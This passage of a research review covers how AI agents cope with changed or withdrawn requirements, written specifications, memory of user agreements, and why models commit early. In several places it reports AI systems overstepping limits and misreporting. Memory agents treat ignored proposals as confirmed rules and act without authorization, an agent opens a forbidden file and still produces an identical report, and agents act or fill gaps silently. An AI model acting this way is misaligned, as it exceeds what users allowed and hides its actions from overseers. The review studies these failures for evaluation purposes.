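| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0% → 82.0% | 72% → 66% | 49% → 34% | 72% → 0% |
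| Grok 4.20 | 97.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 67% | 50% → 33% | 84% → 0% |

GPT 5.5 lost more on school arithmetic than on repairing software, possibly because the numbers in an arithmetic problem exist only in the conversation, while a software agent can read and run the code to recover if it loses track of the conversation. The software figures are also less certain, since the fall from 86% to 80% is only three repairs out of 50, while the fall on arithmetic is 37 problems out of 200.

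The zeros do not mean that GPT 5.1 and Grok 4.20 misunderstood every request. Agents could make 100 tool calls per turn in the software tests, and Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT 5.1, reached this limit or ran out of time. These agents used most of their calls to look around and fewer than 4 in 100 to run or edit code. The researchers doubled the limit for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which hit it more readily, so DeepSeek's unchanged 76% is not directly comparable with the zeros.

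Tack and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately. These are the scores for GPT 5.5.

| Changes in the conversation | Arithmetic | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Two added details | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Two replaced details | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Two switches | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |

The researchers conclude that switching is consistently the hardest kind of change. That holds for arithmetic and database queries, but on search, late details hurt performance far more than switches did. Replacing a detail had little effect on GPT 5.5's performance on any task. However, the simulated user usually announced a correction with a phrase such as "Wait, I need to correct that", which real people don't always do.

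### Changes that the user rejects or withdraws

A change that the user considers and rejects should not affect the model's answer. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Intent-Eval, a set of 414 tasks in arithmetic, code, database queries and tool use. In one task, the model has to work out how much a chef spends on 4 bags of onions, each weighing 50 pounds, at $1.50 a pound. Partway through, the user suggests that the chef bought 2 bags. The correct answer is $150 if the user then accepts the suggestion and $300 if the user rejects it.

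The researchers compared these conversations with an uninterrupted one and with one in which the user only asked two questions about the existing requirement. They averaged the results over eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and several small ones.

| How the model received the task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 91.7% |
| In pieces, over several turns | 55.4% |
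| In pieces, with two questions about a requirement | 51.0% |
| In pieces, with a change that the user accepted | 49.9% |
| In pieces, with a change that the user rejected | 47.4% |

Mentioning a rejected change therefore lowered accuracy by 8 points. Asking two harmless questions instead caused more than half as large a drop, so some of the loss comes from any extra talk. The effect grew with repetition. In a longer test on four models, four rejected suggestions lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 points for four rounds of questions.

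The average hides large differences between models. Based on the published scores, a rejected change lowered Claude Sonnet 5's score by about 3 points, GPT-5.6 Luna's by about 9 and the small Qwen3-8B's by nearly 19. The low scores for tasks given in pieces also call for some caution. Three quite different models each got exactly 45 of the 107 database tasks right in the uninterrupted conversation, which suggests that something in the set-up limited their scores. The differences between conversations are probably more reliable than the scores themselves.

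A user may also withdraw a requirement that did apply for a while. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a test called IntentFlux around requirements that the user later replaces or withdraws. They invented requirements for the user to withdraw later, and kept only those that would change the grade if the agent still obeyed them, so an agent that ignored the withdrawal would fail.

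Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, attempted 125 tasks. They earned full marks on 58% to 64% of them when the final task was stated directly. In the hardest conversations, this fell to between 18% and 26%, with Claude Opus 4.7 dropping from 59.2% to 18.4%. The measure is strict, since 42 of the tasks ask for captions or summaries, which almost never earn full marks.

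To check whether conversation length caused the low scores, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-122B conversations with just as many turns but no changes to the requirements. It averaged 0.73 out of 1, close to the 0.78 it earned from a single message and well above the 0.47 it earned when requirements changed. But the conversations without changes stated the whole task in the first message, so the gap between 0.73 and 0.47 includes the effect of receiving details late as well as the effect of having them replaced or withdrawn.

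When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that agents often did leave out a requirement the user had deleted, so the low scores also don't show that agents mostly obeyed withdrawn requests. In tool-use tasks, a common error after the user replaced a requirement was to put the new value in the wrong place, as if the analyst had heard "one day before" and changed the clinic's cancellation deadline instead of the reminder.

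### Changes that nobody announces

The users in these tests always said what had changed. But a real manager may decide after a meeting that leaving patients untreated is worse than leaving doctors idle, and not mention it until the analyst asks.

In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) combined unannounced changes with misunderstandings. Their test, Drift-Bench++, covers online shopping and customer service for a shop and an airline. The simulated user starts with a faulty request, such as one that leaves something out or rests on a false belief. The user may then change goals without fully saying so, sometimes because the agent's question made them reconsider. Each question uses up some of the user's limited patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more.

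With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, agents that never asked questions succeeded after a change of goal in 46% of shopping tasks, 33% of shop-service tasks and 29% of airline tasks. A simple agent that could ask questions succeeded in 49%, 56% and 41%. The airline results varied a lot between runs, but the large gain in shop service makes sense because an agent can't discover an unannounced change by reading the conversation so far.

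Asking helped overall with all five models the researchers tried, but the best of the more elaborate methods succeeded in at most 72% of all shop-service tasks.

They also examined 16,596 sessions from a working agent product. Among those on which two AI judges strictly agreed, 23.7% contained a mismatch between what the user said and what the user wanted. Sessions with a mismatch needed more tool calls and received lower ratings. Difficult tasks could cause both the mismatch and the extra work, so the comparison does not show how much work better communication would save.

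### Three ways to get a change wrong

A wrong result after a change can come from three different failures, and each calls for a different response.

**Not noticing the change.** The analyst keeps counting every clinic after the manager has asked for only the evening one. Tack and colleagues tested whether GPT 5.1 noticed such changes by asking it, after each turn of the arithmetic conversations, what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time when the user had added two details and 96% when the user had announced changes to two, but only 82% when the user had switched tasks twice.

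**Noticing the change but keeping an old detail.** The analyst knows that the text should go out one day before, but the program is still set to two. In one Intent-Eval problem about how much more Jairus earns than Jenny, the user suggested raising his pay from $0.80 to $0.90 per task, then said the revision did not work, but GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90. In another, the user accepted a rise in a car payment from 20% of a paycheck to 21%, but Claude Sonnet 5 calculated with 20%.

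Chen and colleagues looked at answers that were right in the uninterrupted conversation but became wrong after a change. The rejected value appeared in 60% of the new errors after a rejection, and the old value appeared in 31% of the new errors after an acceptance. Both figures may overstate how often the answers used these values, because the check counted any mention, including one in an explanation or a comment.

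One failure is updating a detail without redoing the earlier work that used it. For example, the analyst corrects the count of missed appointments but leaves in the report last week's cost estimate, which used the old count. This failure is the hardest to notice because the part the manager asked about is now right.

It is also the one that researchers have measured least directly. *DynaRev* comes closest. It used a language model to judge agents' first responses to a change, and the model rated about two thirds of them sensible. Even after a sensible first response, agents on average left between 28% and 41% of the changed requirements unmet at the end. Some of these failures had other causes, such as running out of steps. In one case, an agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable, then chose the more expensive one.

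The five models fully completed between 28% (GPT-6.1 Sol) and 43% (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) of *DynaRev*'s 181 tasks. The tasks are difficult even without changes, so these rates do not measure how much the changes lower performance.

A manager can tell the three failures apart with a few checks. If the system gives the wrong answer to "What is the task now?", it has missed the change. If it answers correctly but the work still contains the old value, it has kept an old detail. To find work the system should have redone, the manager can ask which results depended on the old value and check each one.

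### What restating the task recovers

The simplest remedy is to restate the whole current task. Several of these studies tried it, and the table puts their scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The studies measure different things, so comparisons are useful only within a row.

| Remedy | Model and tasks | Fixed task | Without remedy | With remedy | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User restates everything once, at the end | GPT-4o, four kinds of task | 93.0 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 52% |
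| User repeats all earlier details at every turn | GPT-4o, same tasks | 93.0 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 18% |
| Program supplies the correct current task at every turn | GPT 5.5, database queries with two switches | 80 | 65 | 75 | 67% |
| A model keeps a list of current requirements | Qwen3.5-122B, IntentFlux | 77.8 | 36.7 | 46.7 | 24% |
| Program supplies the correct final task | Qwen3.5-122B, IntentFlux | 77.8 | 36.7 | 54.9 | 44% |

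Restating the task helped in all of these tests but never recovered the whole loss. In the last row, the model had an exact statement of the task and still scored far below its result on the fixed task. The old conversation was still in its context and seems to have kept interfering.

The restatements in the table are also easier to produce in a test than at work. Laban and colleagues note that a real user does not know which turn will be the last. In their test, the final restatement also included a statement that the model's earlier answers were wrong. The program that supplied the correct current task could do so because the researchers had written the conversation. Otherwise, an AI system has to work out the current task itself and may get it wrong.

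The fourth row describes StateForge, which the IntentFlux researchers designed to drop replaced requirements and any conclusions that depended on them. The design is sensible, but a plain recap of the task may work just as well. In a second run with matched computing effort, the recap scored 44.1 and StateForge 42.8, too close to tell apart. Software that only summarized or compressed the old conversation helped little or not at all, since a summary can keep an old value next to its replacement.

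Restating the task worked best in a live test with deliveries, shops and travel bookings. Qwen3.5-122B's average score fell from 69.7 to 59.4 when the user changed their mind, but rose to 72.0 when the user also restated the final task at the end. The model completed 19% of tasks perfectly in all three conditions, so the restatement only improved partly successful work.

Chen and colleagues tried training instead. They gave one copy of a model only the complete current task. They gave a second copy the whole conversation and trained it to match the first copy's predictions. Across four fairly small models, this raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 51.1%. It helped most with tool use and least with code. After a rejected change, it did no better than ordinary training on correct answers, and on arithmetic it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 38% to 23%. The researchers did not try it on a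 leading model.

Users can also start again. Laban and colleagues advise those whose conversation has gone wrong to gather all the requirements into one instruction and open a new conversation. This suits a task that has so far produced only text in the chat, but it can be bad advice for an agent halfway through a job. In *DynaRev*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.65 out of 1 when it carried on after each change. It scored 0.72 and took fewer steps when the accumulated instructions were combined into one and the browser was left as it was. When the browser was also reset, it scored only 0.53, because it had to repeat work that was still good.

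For the clinic, this favors sending one fresh message after a change: "Count missed appointments at the evening clinic only, for last month, leaving out slots that another patient filled. Keep the list you have and filter it." The message tells the system to keep the month's list because it is still usable. It doesn't mention the flu clinic, which the manager considered and rejected. Nobody has directly tested leaving out a rejected option, but Intent-Eval gives a reason not to mention a requirement that doesn't apply.

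## Writing the task down and getting it checked

By now the manager and the analyst have agreed that late cancellations count as missed, that refilled slots don't, and that the desk needs an hour's warning to fill a slot. These agreements exist only in their memories and a few messages. If the manager gives the next job to an AI system in a new session, somebody has to work them out again. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with coding agents. When a developer explains a task only in a chat, teammates can't review the explanation and later agents can't read it.

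People can inspect a written specification. The receptionist, who missed the meeting, can object to a particular sentence, and anyone can test the finished system against the specification. Writing it also exposes decisions that nobody has made. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed one developer who asks, "is that what I want?" while reading an agent's draft.

### What each form lets people check

| Form | Who can check it | What it tends to leave out |
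|---|---|---|
| Prose requirements | Anyone who knows the work and has time to read | Second meanings of ordinary words |
| Worked examples | The manager and receptionist, who can call each one right or wrong | Cases nobody thought of, and the rule behind the examples |
| Acceptance tests | A person can approve them and a computer can often run them | Anything hard to measure, and whether the requirement was worth having |
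| Prototype | The people who will use the system | What happens behind the screen, such as which records it opens |
| Step-by-step plan | Someone who knows how to do the work | Whether the result will solve the problem |

A manager who has only a technical plan to approve can't judge most of what it describes. Many specifications include the same kind of technical detail. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to examine specification files from 266 popular software projects, and estimated that 77.6% contained details of how to build the software. Most of those named things like functions or library versions. These can change while the intended behavior stays the same, so a file that names them goes out of date sooner.

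### One requirement in three forms

As prose, the requirement that cancellations reach the desk in time, without more phone calls, might read:

"When a patient cancels by text at least an hour before an appointment, the system shall show the slot as free on the reception screen within one minute, so that the receptionist can offer it to someone else. Nobody at the clinic should have to answer a call."

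That seems complete until the analyst writes some examples.

| Appointment | What happens | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9:30 | The patient texts "cancel" at 8:00 | Show 9:30 as free by 8:01 |
| Tuesday, 9:30 | The patient texts "cancel" at 9:10 | Show 9:30 as free, marked "short notice" |
| Tuesday, 9:30 and 9:45, for two children | Their parent texts "cancel" at 8:00 | Ask which appointment the parent means |

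The prose does not cover the second and third rows, so the manager has to decide what should happen. The first row can then become an acceptance test:

1. Book a test patient for 9:30 tomorrow.
2. At 8:00 tomorrow, text "cancel" from that patient's number.
3. The test passes if the reception screen shows 9:30 as free by 8:01 and the clinic's phone has not rung because of the cancellation.

The analyst can repeat this test after every change to the program, but somebody still has to watch the desk, because the test would pass even if the receptionist were too busy to look at the screen. Roughly the same thing went wrong with the voicemails.

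### Plans and specification files in coding tools

Coding tools now offer a plan mode, in which the agent reads the existing files and proposes a plan, and the user approves it before the agent edits anything. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes this mode in Claude Code, but on several paid subscriptions, sessions start by default in a different mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends planning when requirements are unclear and skipping it for obvious fixes. xAI's agent can also enter plan mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous.

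Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* advises engineers to ask what a change could break, which step is riskiest and which options Claude rejected. It also advises them to revise the plan until an engineer who never saw the conversation could do the work from the plan alone. This is a good test of any specification, since people who only overhear a conversation tend to misunderstand it.

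The other approach, spec-driven development, keeps the specification in files that guide the agent. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced Spec Kit, a toolkit in which the user describes what to build and why, and the agent writes the full specification, then a technical plan, then a list of tasks. Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit* describes another command that makes the agent look for gaps in the specification, ask about them and add the answers. Amazon's tool Kiro also divides the work into requirements, design and tasks, according to its *Concepts* page.

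### Whether this improves the work

The best controlled evidence on plan modes comes from *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026). In this Microsoft study, 24 people did two spreadsheet tasks, such as making a household budget or choosing a vacation, one with a plan mode and one without. In plan mode, they answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions and spent fewer turns refining the result (1.4, against 2.2). They preferred plan mode on most measures, but they took longer with it (10.4 minutes, against 8.8), and the finished spreadsheets had much the same features.

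Only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan they saw. Some of the unchanged plans were probably fine, but people also approve bad ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of AI assistants for daily tasks, reports that some participants missed errors in plans they were supposed to fix. A preliminary study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), found signs that letting a model refine its plan can raise people's trust without making them better at judging the plan.

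Most of the 21 practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed thought specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team reported on Reddit that, in its own comparison, spec-driven work used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and that they could not prove it improved the code. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) found fewer bugs per line in projects with better specifications, but the correlation was weak (−0.18), and careful teams may simply write both better specifications and code with fewer bugs.

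*SWE-Proof* (2026) helps explain the mixed results. Its specifications are formal, which means they are precise enough for a computer to check a proof that the code meets them. Agents that wrote their own specification fixed no more software problems than agents without one. Agents that received a correct specification fixed 94.0% to 96.2%, up from 85.0%. Some of this gain, but less than half, came from learning which functions to change.

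A specification helps if it contains something true that the agent would otherwise have missed. An agent that misreads the request will write the misreading into the specification. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if the same agent also writes the code and the tests, all three can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

Investigating first may avoid this. In *SpecFirst* (2026), one agent explored how a program should behave and wrote a specification before another agent built it. Agents that started building directly tended to stop early, with budget left, because they didn't know enough about the required behavior. But extra detail doesn't always help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) describes programming problems that models solved only after the researchers removed or softened wording that had pointed them to a wrong solution.

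### Whether agents can write the specification with someone

*Turning Intent into Specifications*, by Wang, Han and colleagues, introduced SpecBench to test this. (The separate *SpecBench* (2026) tests reasoning about design proposals in open-source projects.) Each agent receives a short request for software and a summary of the user's earlier conversations about other projects, and can ask a simulated user a limited number of questions. The benchmark has 50 projects, including a clinic scheduling system, and 48 simulated users, including a yoga teacher with no coding experience who wants people to stop double-booking.

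In the first task, the agent may ask 0, 5 or 10 questions. It then predicts the user's answers to 80 multiple-choice questions about the design, and its score is the share it gets right. Questions on which the user has no preference don't count.

In the second task, the agent writes a specification with nine sections, including core features, constraints, success metrics and what is out of scope. Three AI models play the user and rate the specification from 1 to 5 on coverage, precision, consistency, insight and readability.

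| Agent | Cases where 10 questions beat none (first task) | Questions used out of 10 (first task) | Runs that stopped asking early (first task) | Specification score (second task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddy | 92% | 10.0 | 0% | 4.28 |
| Claude Code | 80% | 10.0 | 1% | 4.24 |
| Cursor CLI | 78% | 9.9 | 3% | 4.19 |
| Gemini CLI | 61% | 9.2 | 17% | 3.52 |

Wang and colleagues report that Gemini CLI tended to overestimate how well it understood the user and stop asking too soon, while Claude Code and Cursor CLI asked about every ambiguity until they had used all their questions. But on average Gemini CLI stopped only slightly early, after 9.2 of its 10 questions. Its larger problem was that the answers helped it less than they helped the other two. Using every question is reasonable in the first task, where ten questions can't settle 80 choices, but harder to defend in the second, where further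 questions added little and sometimes made the specification worse.

Buddy is the researchers' own agent. It lists the main design choices and asks three simulated users, built from the real user's history, what the real user would want. If all three confidently agree on a choice, Buddy adopts their answer. Otherwise, it asks the real user. In the second task, Buddy asked the fewest questions and scored highest, though only 0.04 points above Claude Code. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the three judges. The other two agents used different models, so the differences in the table may reflect the models as well as the harnesses.

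If an agent settled some of the clinic's choices this way, the manager would need to see which ones. Otherwise the specification would mix the manager's decisions with the agent's guesses about them.

### Whether agreements survive in an agent's memory

The same confusion can arise when an agent condenses old conversations into notes. Suppose an AI system suggests to the clinic manager, "I could cancel any appointment that the patient hasn't confirmed by noon the day before." The manager changes the subject. A month later, the system must not treat this suggestion as a rule the manager had agreed to and start cancelling appointments just because it appears in the notes.

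*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 160 situations of this kind. Each had two matching conversation histories in which an assistant made the same proposal, such as declining sales pitches. The user accepted it in one and ignored it in the other. The same occasion to act on the proposal later arose in both, and the agent should act if the user had accepted and ask if not. It earned credit only if it got both cases right, so an agent that always acted or always asked would score zero.

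Across four memory systems and four models, the best score was 23%. Agents given the full conversations instead of condensed notes scored only 3% to 14%, so lost information was not the whole problem. Agents were mostly somewhat better at respecting limits, but still poor. When a user accepted a proposal only for certain situations, the best combination got 43% of those pairs right.

Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, scored between 6% and 21%. When they stored an agent's suggestion that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time.

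Recording whether the user had accepted each proposal helped a great deal. DeepSeek's model, with reasoning switched on, got 7% of pairs right from the proposals alone and 73% when it also received this record. Chen and colleagues then built an add-on that keeps a list of who proposed what, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, and checks the list before any consequential action. With one memory system, the add-on raised a Qwen model's score from 21% to 51% and cut its unauthorized actions from 44% to 8%.

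Agreement is less clear in real conversations. Chen and colleagues estimate that users accept about 41% of assistants' proposals only implicitly, for example by carrying on as if they had agreed. A system that required an explicit yes would often ask about things the user considers settled, but those extra questions are worth asking before cancelling patients' appointments.

A specification can also become wrong after everyone has accepted it. If the file requires an hour's warning and the clinic later chooses two, the specification is out of date until someone edits it. If the clinic still wants one hour but the agent builds a system that requires two, the agent has departed from the specification. Agarwal and colleagues point out that in both cases a test can show that the system and the specification disagree, but not which one is wrong.

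### Why people may check less after answering questions

All of this depends on a person reading carefully, which good clarifying questions may make less likely. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) tested this with 180 people, who each used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of them two questions before answering, and answered the others immediately.

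Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. The lock, for example, had to be installed within a week, but people could choose whether to install it themselves. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts.

The researchers prepared the answers in advance to control the mistakes. They had four paragraphs for each part. Each of the two possible preferences had one paragraph that met the requirement and one that broke it. The software assembled answers from these paragraphs based on what the person had chosen. Each person saw one correct answer and two that broke a single requirement. A faulty answer might respect someone's wish to install the lock themselves but break a requirement by having it arrive in two weeks. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find the fault by checking the answer against them.

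| Share of answers accepted unchanged | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers | 39% | 52% |
| Fault in a part the assistant had asked about | – | 60% |
| Fault in the part it had not asked about | – | 43% |

People who had answered questions read each answer for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but their general trust in the assistant was not significantly higher.

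Zheng and colleagues suggest that when people answer a question and then see their answer reflected, that part of the task feels settled, as grounding theory predicts. The assistant had understood the preference, such as who would install the lock, but that was no evidence about the delivery date. The assistant's answers also suited people better, which may have made people less critical, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

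The questions did not clearly make people worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones. People accepted more of both, and the gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. The study also held the number of faulty answers constant, whereas useful questions should reduce it. If acceptance rates stayed as they were in the study, questions would need to prevent a quarter of faulty answers to keep people from accepting more of them in total.

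The participants were choosing for invented situations, so a late lock would not have affected them. A clinic manager has more reason to check, but also has far more than 200 words to read.

### Reviewing the work

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a review should make it easy to challenge a claim that the work is correct, because clicking "approve" takes much less effort than checking. These steps apply that idea to the clinic. Nobody has tested them together, but most follow from the evidence above.

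1. List the hard constraints separately from the preferences before the work arrives. The hour's warning and the ban on opening mental health records are constraints, while the tone of the text messages is a preference. A message in exactly the right tone can still go to the wrong person.
2. Check each constraint against evidence other than the system's own summary. The manager can approve the acceptance test and watch it run. The ban on records needs a look at the access log, because in *AM-Bench* an agent opened a forbidden file and still produced an identical report.
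3. Look first at the subjects the system asked about. If it asked whether patients would prefer a reminder in the morning or the evening, check that the reminder also goes out on the right day.
4. Follow up anything that seems odd. When Zheng and colleagues' participants later said they had only suspected a problem, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 90% of the time.
5. Show the specification and the result to someone who wasn't in the conversation. The receptionist hasn't spent twenty minutes answering the system's questions, and knows what happens at eight o'clock on a Tuesday.

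## Why AI systems commit early, and what changes that

If the manager asks an AI system for "something to cut missed appointments", the system will usually start building, even if it could have recognized that "missed" is ambiguous. Researchers have proposed four main causes. Outsiders can test a prompt or a harness by changing it, but they can't retrain a commercial model, so most of the evidence about training comes from smaller open models.

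| Proposed cause | Where researchers have tested it by changing it | What is still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Raters and reward models judge single replies | One small open model | That this explains the leading commercial models |
| Training tasks are complete, and there is nobody to ask | Several open models | The same |
| Prompts and harnesses discourage questions | Open and commercial models | How much this matters in everyday products |
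| Models follow cues in the situation and neglect the task | Seven small open models | That training has the same effect on commercial models |

### What developers want at a gap

Early commitment is partly deliberate. The Model Spec is OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an agent with an underspecified instruction should fill in details itself while carefully controlling its real-world side effects. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) add that agents should stay within a scope the user has at least implicitly agreed to and prefer reversible actions. So an agent at the clinic could choose the wording of a reminder, but shouldn't text a thousand patients on a guess.

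Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a default from the February 2025 version of the Model Spec that models should state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI told agents to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment where instructions don't cover the situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform that understanding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.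 OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet the new version, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that asking too much can waste a lot of time on a long task, because Claude has to wait for a person to answer. Claude should therefore look for ways to ask questions while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. A pause is more likely to be worth the wait just before a destructive action. Asking less is also a selling point. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.4 as delivering what people asked for with "less back and forth".

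An agent that fills in a missing detail and says so would satisfy both companies, but none of this supports doing it silently. Yet the research agents that Wen and colleagues tested usually answered without mentioning the gap.

### Rewards for a single reply

Developers commonly train a model on ratings of its replies. These ratings come from people or from a reward model, a second model that predicts what people would prefer. A rater who sees only one reply may rate a full answer higher than a reply that asks a question, because the question leaves the work undone.

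In an example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives a full function that also converts everything to lowercase and removes common words, which the user never requested. Another reply asks about such choices first. The full answer scored higher on helpfulness. Both replies scored zero on code correctness, since one had the wrong code and the other had none. When the researchers also simulated and scored the next few turns, the reply that asked first scored much higher than the full answer.

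They also trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with different rewards. On a writing task, the copies whose rewards took later turns into account produced better documents and gave the user less text to read. Copies rewarded for the immediate reply did worse, even when those rewards included efficiency and interactivity. This is direct evidence that single-reply rewards can limit a model's performance, though it comes from only one small model.

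### Training tasks with nobody to ask

Agents also learn from tasks with checkable answers, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* that the people who build these tasks deliberately make each one self-contained. An agent that practices only on self-contained tasks has no reason to ask a question, and it can't ask one if the exercise doesn't include a user.

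Training models on different tasks changes their behavior. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) describes ClarifyCoder, a model trained on programming problems that need clarification. Its rate of good questions was 51.9%, more than double that of the models it was compared with.

An agent rewarded for correct answers can still learn to ask questions. Sun and colleagues trained a model on vague requests and gave it a simulated user to question. When they didn't reward the quality of its questions, it asked more and more that the user couldn't answer or would have to research. This suggests that agents hold back questions more because their training lacks vague requests and users to ask than because it rewards success.

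### Prompts and harnesses

This cause has the most direct evidence, because researchers can keep the model fixed and change what surrounds it. How often some models asked questions depended heavily on the harness in *AM-Bench* and on the wording of the instructions in *Ambig-SWE*.

But giving a model a way to ask questions is not enough. When Sun and colleagues let an untrained model question the user about vague tasks, its results did not improve. They blame a poor strategy for asking.

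### Acting without a task

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would act without knowing the task. They took 400 moments from the middle of tasks in three simulated settings: household chores, science experiments and online shopping. At each moment, they replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left the action history, current situation and available actions unchanged. The instructions explicitly allowed the models to ask a clarifying question. Each model responded ten times to each moment. The table shows how often each model acted instead of asking for the task.

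| Model | Chores | Science | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

Models acted more often when the situation suggested a next step. For example, if an agent has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, the obvious next step is to open it. In the household setting, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses with a cue like this, and in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

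Many models acknowledged that the task was missing. DeepSeek did so in 920 of its 960 shopping actions and went ahead anyway. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated the goal, then reasoned that it must have wanted grey curtains because it had just clicked "grey", and bought them.

Acting without a stated task was not always a mistake, since the earlier steps often hint at the goal and looking in a drawer does no harm. When Qwen3-8B acknowledged that the task was missing and acted anyway, only about half of its actions depended on the goal in chores, compared with 99% in shopping. A real manager wouldn't send "xxxx" as a request, so these rates don't measure how often agents ignore ordinary requests.

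Liu and colleagues suggest that training on recorded demonstrations contributes to early commitment. A model can predict the next recorded action by checking the task or by continuing the usual sequence, and it gets the same score either way. To test this, they trained seven open models on demonstrations with complete tasks. As training went on, the models gave less attention (the weight a model puts on each part of its input) to the task description and more to the current situation.

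Attention is only an indirect sign of what a model uses, so the researchers also swapped the task for one that made the recorded action wrong. In most settings, models repeated the wrong action more often after more training. One model, which had learned to restate the task before acting, correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

Liu and colleagues' remedy trains the model to keep assigning a recorded response a lower probability when the original task is replaced with a different one. Chen and colleagues' training for changed requests also aims to make a model's predictions depend on the task. On unfamiliar tasks, Liu and colleagues' remedy raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate from 42.5% to 47.6%, and the model repeated fewer wrong actions. The replacement tasks had to resemble the originals, since random ones gave little or no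 benefit. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the remedy made the model ask more questions.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

CollabLLM, the training method that Wu and colleagues designed, gives a reply credit for what happens after it. Another model plays the user and continues the conversation several times from that reply. The reward is the average over those continuations of

task success − length penalty + interactivity.

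Task success compares the final result with a known good one. The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1, and a third model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system counts the clinic's missed appointments immediately, and 40% of the simulated conversations end with the right count. With a length penalty of 0.3 and an interactivity score of 0.4, the reward is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.5. If it first asks about late cancellations, 90% end with the right count, the conversation is shorter and the interactivity score is higher, so the reward might be 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.4. Training would favor the question. Looking two turns ahead gave the best balance between results and the computation required.

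In tests with a simulated user, one trained version of Llama passed 13.0% of the coding tests, compared with 9.3% before training and 11.0% for an untrained copy instructed to ask questions. Its math accuracy rose from 11.0% to 16.5%. These are low scores from a weak model, but it improved on all three kinds of task.

The training also carried over to a separate set of questions about short texts. The model asked about 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, and about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. It had become better at telling the two apart, but it also asked more needless questions.

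### Rewarding the right questions

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI, the small model that asks about software problems before a separate agent starts coding, by rewarding the questions themselves. They decided against rewarding the agent's success because each set of questions would have needed a full coding run of up to 30 steps, and the result would not have shown which question helped.

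After some initial training on examples, CLARITI's questions went through four checks:

1. The report must not already contain the answer.
2. The question must be specific to this problem, and not repeat another one.
3. The full report must contain the answer, as a sign that the user could give it.
4. The question should concern the kind of information that had mattered most in the researchers' earlier analysis.

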